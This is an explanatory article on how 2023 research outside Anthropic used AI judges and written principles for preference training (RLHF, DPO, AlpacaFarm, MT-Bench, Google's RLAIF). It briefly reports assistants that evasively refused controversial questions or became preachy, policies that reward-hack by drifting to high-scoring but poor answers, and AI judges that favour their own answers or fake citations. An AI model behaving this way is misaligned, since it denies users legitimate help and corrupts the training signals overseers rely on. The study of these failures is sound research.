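# How researchers outside Anthropic took up AI feedback and written principles in 2023

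## Preference training and constitutional AI at the start of 2023

During 2023, researchers outside the AI company Anthropic began to train chat models on the judgments of other models instead of those of paid human raters. Anthropic had published the idea in December 2022 as constitutional AI, but kept its code and trained models private. Google, IBM, Meta, Hugging Face and several university groups rebuilt parts of the method, most often the AI judge and much less often the written principles that gave the method its name.

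### How preference training works

A chat assistant begins as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Willison (2023) called a language model "a sentence completion engine". For example, a base model given a question may continue with more questions instead of answering.

The usual first step toward an assistant is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. As Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, write it, the training minimizes

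$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the example answer, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. The loss falls as the example answers become more probable. People can write the examples, or a stronger model (a teacher) can generate them.

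Good answers take time to write, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better. A preference pair records that judgment as a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these pairs into a training signal in two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes both stages in a notation that most later papers share.

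The first stage trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that ties the chance of winning a comparison to the gap between two hidden scores. The reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two answers score the same, the predicted chance that the first one wins is 50%. A lead of one point makes it about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes nothing.

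In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the chat model itself, now called the policy, so that its answers score well:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those in its training data. A policy that moves too far from the frozen copy will produce odd answers that score highly but have little merit, which is called reward hacking. Most groups ran this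 stage with an algorithm called PPO, which requires generating new answers throughout training and is hard to tune.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the RL loop. The derivation starts from a known fact about the objective above: for any reward $r$, the best possible policy has an exact form, the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

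$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. It cancels, which leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its frozen copy:

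$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where the ratio $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the frozen copy's.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1 and the loss gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest changes for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), DPO matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

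DPO made preference training much easier for small laboratories, which now needed only a file of labeled pairs and a starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches Bradley–Terry rewards, the KL penalty, PPO and DPO in a single chapter.

These formulas work the same way whether a person or a language model picks the winner, so AI feedback can use a model in place of the person.

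### Constitutional AI

In its RLHF work before constitutional AI, Anthropic had used crowdworkers for every label. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked some workers to choose the more helpful of two answers and others to provoke the model and choose the more harmful one. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion, the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could give canned refusals for the rest of the conversation.

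In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They replaced the labels with short principles in plain English, 16 for each of the method's two stages.

The first stage, critique and revision, begins with an assistant that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. In the paper's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify how its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it replies that the break-in invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. They next ask for a rewrite, and the revised answer advises against the break-in. The team repeated this cycle four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 provocative prompts, and a model had written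 the rest. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage is RLHF, except that a model compares the answers instead of a person. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to a provocative prompt. A judge, which in most of the experiments is a plain pretrained model, receives the conversation, both answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random. One such principle is to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the label. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which record only the preferred answer. In a variant where the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were far too extreme, and the team had to clamp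 them to between 40% and 60%.

The remaining steps are the usual ones of training a reward model and then running RL. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models that Anthropic had trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, its replies became preachy, and many included reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

That win over human labels deserves some caution. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who evaluated the models to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that those labels probably taught the rival model to evade. The two systems therefore differed in the labeling criteria as well as in who did the labeling. The paper shows that AI labels can work, but not whether they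 are as good as human labels collected under the same instructions.

The evidence about the principles is even weaker. Using more of them in the revision stage did not noticeably raise harmlessness scores. In the labeling stage, drawing from all 16 made the reward model more robust than relying on one, and rewording some principles seemed to make the assistant less accusatory, but the paper presents both findings as qualitative impressions. It also describes the choice of principles as ad hoc.

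Constitutional AI still relied on human raters, though people often describe it as doing without them. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, and the assistant that wrote the first drafts had itself been trained with human feedback. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) make this their main criticism of earlier AI feedback. They argue that it improved the safety of models that had already been through RLHF, and so still depended on the human labels RLHF requires.

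Anthropic published a repository with the principles, example prompts and sample answers, but did not release the training code or the models. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had to re-implement constitutional AI to use it as a baseline for their own method.

### What open researchers had

The most important resource for researchers outside Anthropic was LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released to researchers on 24 February 2023 in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter model, which could run on a single graphics processor, outscored OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. Meta restricted the models to noncommercial research and said it would grant access case by case (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023).

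LLaMA was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The quick fix was to fine-tune it on the outputs of a model that had. In March, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them for under $100. In a blind comparison by five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Later that month, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, for about $300. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the team put Vicuna's quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

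Models built to imitate ChatGPT had learned less from it than they appeared to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built a series of these imitators and found that crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best one's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, broad imitation brought no improvement over the base model, and sometimes a decline. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but got facts wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', which is a concern for anyone who plans to use a model as a judge.

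Alpaca and Vicuna were SFT models. Preference training, by then routine at the leading companies, was scarce in open work, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *UltraFeedback*, blame the data first of all. They counted the pairs in the main human-labeled sets:

| Dataset | What people compared | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | Answers from an assistant | 118,263 |
| OpenAI Summarization | Summaries | 92,858 |
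| OpenAI WebGPT | Answers researched on the web | 19,578 |
| OpenAssistant | Replies in general conversation | 17,966 |
| QA Feedback | Answers to factual questions | 17,118 |

Three of the five cover a single task. Of the two general ones, the larger was Anthropic's own. The other came from *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated messages in 35 languages. For scale, Meta used about 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2 later that year, by Sun and colleagues' count.

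AI labelers were appealing because they cost much less than human ones. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted OpenAI's models to label data in place of crowdworkers and paid $6 per 1,000 annotations, about a fiftieth of the human price. At that rate, labeling as many pairs as OpenAssistant yielded would cost roughly $108, though the comparison is a little unfair to OpenAssistant's volunteers, who also wrote the conversations. Labeling all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons would cost about $1,100, compared with some $55,000 for crowdworkers.

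AI feedback was attractive for more than its price. A policy in training drifts toward whatever its reward model overrates, and the standard remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers. Anthropic's RLHF team did this roughly every week, which few universities could afford with human raters. Changing the training goal also requires collecting human labels again, whereas with an AI judge researchers can edit a sentence in its instructions and rerun the job.

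### Three questions for every later study

"AI feedback" soon covered work that had little in common beyond a model somewhere in the labeling. Three questions separate the cases:

1. Who labels? It may be people, the model in training, another model, or a mixture. In constitutional AI, people judged helpfulness and a model judged harm.
2. What written text guides the label? It may be a constitution, a detailed scoring rubric, or a bare request to pick the better answer. A study of the last kind can show that AI labels are useful, but it says nothing about written principles.
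3. Is the judge stronger than the model in training? Anthropic's judge was one of its own pretrained models. Dubois and colleagues used OpenAI's best models to label answers from a 7-billion LLaMA.

The third question, the easiest to overlook and perhaps the most important, is whether a much weaker model graded by GPT-4 improves because of preference training itself or because of distillation, in which the student picks up some of GPT-4's abilities through the labels. Distillation doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available. Sharma and colleagues later found that, in several popular open recipes, nearly all of the apparent gain came from using a weak teacher for SFT and then a strong judge.

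## Measurements of agreement between AI judges and human raters

The simplest way to find out whether a model can replace a human rater is to give both the same pairs of answers and count how often they pick the same one. Three groups did this in 2023. One reported 65% agreement and another 85%, yet both concluded that their judge agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. Part of the gap comes from how they counted agreement, especially on close calls.

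### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm, released in May 2023, as a simulator so that researchers could try out training methods on cheap AI labels and pay for human labels only once a method looked promising. The AI labels therefore had to match people's inconsistency as well as their preferences.

The team wrote prompts for 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003. The prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples, and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One prompt told GPT-4 to prefer long answers, and another told it to prefer short ones. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers because the models tended to favor whichever came first. For labels meant for training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the verdicts at random.

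Flipping labels explains part of the low price. Flipping a quarter of the labels is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses, so the team only had to buy the other half. Without the flips, the price per 1,000 labels doubles to $12, and the saving over crowdworkers falls from fiftyfold to twenty-fivefold.

The team tested 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 25 questions and kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers' own answers. They later dropped one worker who matched GPT-4 only about half the time. This was reasonable, since random clicking would produce the same rate, but removing people for disagreeing with GPT-4 raises the measured agreement between GPT-4 and people. The team reports using 13 crowdworkers for the validation and warns that they may not reflect broader preferences.

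The simulated pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a held-out crowdworker and 68% for the best single GPT-4 prompt.

Simulated and human judges agreed much more on the ranking of training methods than on individual labels. Dubois and colleagues compared 11 systems, training and judging them once with simulated labels and once with human ones. They judged ready-made models such as GPT-4 without training them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order, or 0.94 without the ready-made models. In one of the two mismatches, crowdworkers preferred a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with PPO over ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to length, since they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short.

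A judge can be unreliable on single pairs and still rank systems well, because random errors cancel over hundreds of prompts. Similarly, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and AI ratings of single answers correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait, and substantially better once averaged for each model. This is more reassuring for people who use AI judges to run leaderboards than for people who train on the labels, since systematic errors don't cancel.

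### GPT-4 against experts and crowds

The 85% figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The team wrote 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six models ranging from the LLaMA base model to GPT-4. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of these answers. The team also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better reply.

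GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in both orders. If it changed its verdict after the swap, the researchers recorded a tie. They then computed agreement with and without ties:

| Who is compared | All votes | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first question | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, first question | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena user | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and an Arena user | 54% | 83% |
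| Claude-v1 and an Arena user | 53% | 84% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

With every vote included, GPT-4 scored about the same as AlpacaFarm's annotators. Those crowdworkers could not call a tie, which made their task easier or harder depending on how one counts. The headline figure leaves out the hard votes, which are more than a third of the total (859 of 1,343 remain). It also makes weak judges look good. Claude-v1's many reversals counted as ties and were dropped, which is the only reason it seems nearly as reliable as GPT-4 in the right-hand column.

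The agreement rate also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were close in quality, and nearly always when one was far better. Preference training often compares two answers from the same model, which is closer to the first case.

When an expert disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. Experts called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But people may also be persuaded by an explanation because it is fluent, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

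### The human agreement ceiling

Whether 65% is a good score depends on how often people agree with each other. In an invented example of 100 pairs of answers, 32 pairs have a plainly better answer, which everyone picks. The other 68 are matters of taste, and people split evenly. Two people will agree on all 32 clear pairs and about half of the rest, or about 66% of the total (32 + 34).

No judge can score above 66%, because whatever it picks on the 68 split pairs, half of the people will have picked the other answer. A judge that scores 65% is therefore one point below the maximum, although it appears to be wrong about a third of the time.

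But an AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that every pair has a better answer and each person spots it 78% of the time. Two people would still agree about 66% of the time, because 0.78² + 0.22² ≈ 0.66. A judge that always found the better answer would agree with each person 78% of the time, so 65% would be a mediocre score. AlpacaFarm's published agreement rates are consistent with either scenario.

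Zheng and colleagues use a similar example to explain how GPT-4 could agree with experts more than experts agreed with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, or 33%, but a judge that votes A matches two of the three people. A judge can therefore beat the human figure just by usually voting with the majority. They propose a better upper bound, the agreement between individual experts and the expert majority, which was 90% without ties. GPT-4's 85% is about halfway between that bound and the 81% agreement between two experts.

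Later work often treats agreement among human raters as the limit on how closely an AI judge can match them. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls it the practical ceiling on subjective tasks, where its judge's correlation with people ranged from 0.58 for image generation to 0.16 for inventing acronyms. On some tasks the ceiling is very high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores correlated at 0.967 on average, so noise in the human ratings can hardly explain large gaps between them and the AI judges' scores.

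Raw agreement includes matches that occur by chance, which are more common when most verdicts are the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three AI judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar raw agreement, at 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08.

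### Biases of AI judges

An AI judge's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees the answers. In a deliberately hard test, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question with GPT-3.5 and asked judges to compare them in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%, and nearly all the reversals favored the first answer. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA base model, it kept its verdict in 98.8% of cases. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer judge, which reversed itself on 16.6% of near-ties but only 2.6% of the pairs where people had the strongest preference.

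Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?* (2023) found the same position bias with a different design. The company collected answers to 327 prompts from four open chat models, then had GPT-4 and professional raters from Scale AI score pairs of answers from 1 (first answer much better) to 8 (second much better). GPT-4's scores clustered at 1 even though the answers were in random order. When the researchers added a warning about position bias to the prompt, GPT-4 favored the second answer instead, and Vicuna, one of the four models, fell from first place to third.

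**Length.** Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor longer answers by taking 23 answers that contained a list and padding each with a reworded copy of the list's items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. Such crude repetition made this a fairly easy test, however, and Hugging Face still found GPT-4 heavily biased against short, correct answers.

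One of its examples asks for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A person had answered "Fiction". The chat model Koala wrote a paragraph about magical realism that wrongly described the novel's heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with "her". GPT-4 gave Koala's answer the strongest possible preference and called it more detailed and accurate.

AlpacaFarm's annotators favored answers from the model they ran on. In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues considered the evidence too limited to determine whether the models favored their own answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which reanalyzed the same votes, also found that GPT-4 slightly favored its own answers.

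Hugging Face found that GPT-4 ranked human-written answers below those of three of the four chat models. It suspected that GPT-4 favored models trained on output from GPT-4's model family, a problem researchers later named preference leakage. But many of the human-written answers were very short, and no human raters scored them, so people might also have ranked them low.

When judging answers to math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked directly. When first shown its own solution, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20. Hugging Face found that GPT-4's scores correlated most strongly with human ratings on brainstorming (0.60) and least on coding (0.33).

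More recent judges have not outgrown these biases. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three current models on pairs in which some irrelevant feature favored the wrong answer:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both orders | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Correct despite misleading length | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| Correct despite confident wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |
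| Correct despite polished formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Correct despite fabricated citations | 79% | 71% | 51% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the last four rows, so citing an invented MIT study reduced Gemma to chance level. The first row isn't comparable with GPT-4's 65% in 2023, which came from near-identical answers. Asking the judge to check its first verdict for the bias helped in 20 of 21 cases. Warning it in advance worked better against fake citations, raising Claude to 91%. Self-preference also persists. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels attributing an answer to the judge itself or to another model sway verdicts in both directions. It tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

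### Shared biases and hidden failures

An AI judge's bias lowers its agreement with human raters only if the raters don't share it. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and its simulated annotators 64%. A rule that always picked the longer answer would therefore have matched an individual crowdworker's choices about 62% of the time, close to the simulated pool's 65% agreement. Dubois and colleagues counted the similar preference for length in the simulator's favor, which makes sense if the aim is to imitate crowdworkers but much less if it is to find the better answer.

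AI judges also share biases with each other. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students and six models label the same 300 pairs. The students agreed with each other 77–80% of the time, and the models 90–96%. The models' higher agreement may reflect shared biases rather than better labels.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested that reading on answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective criteria, judges' scores correlated with each other about as well as people's scores did with each other (roughly 0.35 for both), but the correlations between judges' and people's scores were only 0.21 and 0.24. Averaging several judges' scores moved the result toward what the judges had in common, not toward people's scores. On a criterion with checkable requirements, judges reached 88% of the human level. Hugging Face saw the reverse in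 2023, when GPT-4 did best on creative tasks. Newer judges may be better at checking facts, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that comparing a judge with the average of several raters, rather than with one rater, inflates its measured agreement. On the checkable criterion, this alone raised the judge's correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 between two people. AlpacaFarm avoided this by comparing both its annotators and its held-out person with the same majority vote.

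All three studies from 2023 measured general answer quality, mostly helpfulness. Constitutional AI used its judge to assess harm, where decent average agreement can hide a serious failure. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a judge sorted responses by how they handled a request, and matched one human rater on 72 of 105. It did well on plain compliance (35 of 38) and refusal (18 of 21), but matched only 5 of the 27 responses that the rater classed as safe help. A model trained on such labels could get the wrong signal when a good response falls between compliance and refusal.

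### Agreement and training results

AlpacaFarm contains the first evidence that a judge's agreement with human raters is a poor guide to how well its labels train a model. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with PPO on three sets of labels, then had crowdworkers compare each model's outputs with those of text-davinci-003. The model trained on human labels had a win rate of 55%. The model trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, had a win rate of 50%. The model trained on labels from the noisy simulated pool had a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% measured before any preference training. Noise alone can't explain these differences, because the human labels were also inconsistent and still trained the best model.

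In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), two sets of safety labels agreed on 350 of 443 pairs, or 79%. Across five paired training runs, the 93 disagreements were enough to make models trained on the two sets differ by 5 percentage points in how often they refused harmless requests.

Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. For *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained two kinds of judge for creative writing, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but training with the direct judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched comparisons. The test set contained only human-written stories, so it could not measure how accurate a judge remains once the writing model starts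 to drift.

The reference in that experiment was another model, trained on Reddit votes. It also answered directly, which may have favored judges that did the same. When a different AI judge compared the stories, writers trained with the direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to show which was better. It is also unclear what the winning writers had learned, because in one of the settings where the direct judge won, 94% of the best model's stories began with the same line.

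## Google's controlled comparison of AI and human feedback

In AlpacaFarm, human labels trained a better model than AI labels did. A few months later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google ran a more tightly controlled test in *RLAIF* and found no such gap. They trained two copies of one model with the same procedure on the same pairs of answers, which people labeled for one copy and a language model labeled for the other. Human raters liked the two copies about equally on summaries and helpful conversation, and rated the copy trained on AI labels as harmless more often. Constitutional AI had left open whether AI labels could match human ones, because the systems Anthropic compared differed in more than the labeler.

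The study grew over three versions. The first, from September 2023, covered only summaries. The second, from the end of that year, added helpful and harmless conversation and experiments with a labeler no larger than the policy. The version for the ICML conference, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), added another test of helpfulness.

Every model came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The policy and the reward model were both PaLM 2 Extra-Small (XS), and the usual labeler was PaLM 2 Large, which Google had tuned to follow instructions but had not trained with RL. For summaries, the researchers used Reddit posts and the human comparisons OpenAI had collected on them. For conversation, they used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained the policies with REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm related to PPO.

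### From two probabilities to a training label

The labeler's prompt opened with a preamble that explained the task. Some prompts then gave worked examples. The post or conversation and its two candidate answers came next, and the prompt ended with a line such as "Preferred Summary=" for the labeler to complete.

The researchers wrote two preambles for judging summaries. The short one asked the labeler which summary was better. The detailed one, which was more like a rating manual than a constitution, defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each. It described a good summary as one that is understandable on its own, matches the facts of the post, includes the main information, and serves the same purpose as the original.

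With some prompts, the researchers called the labeler model twice. The first call produced an explanation of which answer was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and called the model again for the verdict.

The researchers used the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, rather than the text of its verdict, and rescaled them with a softmax so that they added up to 1. If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens, the rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.2. The result is a soft label, as in constitutional AI.

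To reduce position bias, the researchers labeled each pair in both orders and averaged:

$$p_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,P(\text{“1”}\mid A\text{ first}) + P(\text{“2”}\mid B\text{ first})\,\big]$$

Suppose answer A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Its average is 0.6, so the label for the pair is [0.6, 0.4]. Answer B gets 0.6 when it comes first, so the labeler preferred whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues would have recorded a tie, but the soft label leans toward A because A's score in first position was higher than B's.

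The reward model then has to match that label. If it scores the answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, its cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-p_A)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

With a hard label, $p_A$ is 1 and this is the ordinary reward-model loss. With $p_A = 0.6$, a reward model that scores the answers equally has a loss of 0.693. A lead of one point for A implies a 73% chance that A wins, and the loss is

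$$-0.6\ln 0.731 - 0.4\ln 0.269 \approx 0.188 + 0.525 = 0.713$$

So the loss is higher when A leads by a full point than when the scores are equal. It is lowest, at 0.673, when A leads by about 0.41 points, which corresponds to a 60% preference for A. A hard label for A would keep pushing the scores apart for as long as training continued. Soft labels therefore prevent large score gaps between responses rated nearly equal.

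The experiment did not control for the format of the labels. The human labels were plain choices, while the AI labels carried more information, so some of the AI-labeled copy's success may come from the format rather than the labeler.

### Choosing a prompt and a labeler

Before training anything, Lee and colleagues measured how often each prompt's verdicts matched the human labels, on roughly 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. Some of the results, all with PaLM 2 Large, were:

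| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short preamble | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, reasoning first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed preamble | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning first, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

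The researchers used the best prompt for each task to label its data. They used the detailed preamble with reasoning for summaries, the short preamble with reasoning for helpfulness, and the short preamble with two examples for harmlessness. The harmlessness prompt had the labeler pick the more harmful answer. With samples of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

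The drop with eight examples is too large for that. The team had picked the examples by hand and suspected that they distracted a labeler that could already do the task. In ten further trials, each with one randomly chosen example, the best result only matched the 76.1% that the short prompt reached with no examples.

Reasoning helped a little, even though it was sometimes wrong. In one published case, the labeler rejected a summary for stating that the writer's girlfriend had graduated from college, although the summary mentioned her "lack of college graduation". Sampling 16 lines of reasoning and averaging their verdicts lowered agreement from 78.0% to 76.2% when the reasoning varied slightly, and to 72.8% when it varied a lot.

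Lee and colleagues compare the 78.0% with an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other on 73–77% of OpenAI's pairs. The comparison favors the labeler, because for this test the team kept only pairs on which the human rater had been confident, and those are presumably easier than average.

The size of the labeler mattered far more than the wording of its prompt. The researchers ran the summary task with three sizes of PaLM 2:

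| Labeler | Agreement with people | Picked the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

When PaLM 2 Large chose the same position after the two responses were swapped, it chose the first position 94% of the time. The smaller models favored the second position, and XS chose it in 99% of such cases. XS chose by position on more than half of the pairs, so without averaging over both orders, its labels would have mostly reflected the order of the responses.

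Lee and colleagues also relied on human labels to choose their prompts. They compared the AI labels each prompt produced with thousands of human judgments and chose by agreement, though they describe RLAIF as an alternative "that does not depend on human annotation". A developer starting on a new task would have to collect some human judgments or guess which prompt works.

### What the human raters preferred

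For the evaluation, human raters ranked several policies' answers to the same input, without ties. For harmlessness, they instead rated each answer separately as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 inputs. Their rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named model won, both as measured and after a correction for length:

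| Comparison | As measured | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

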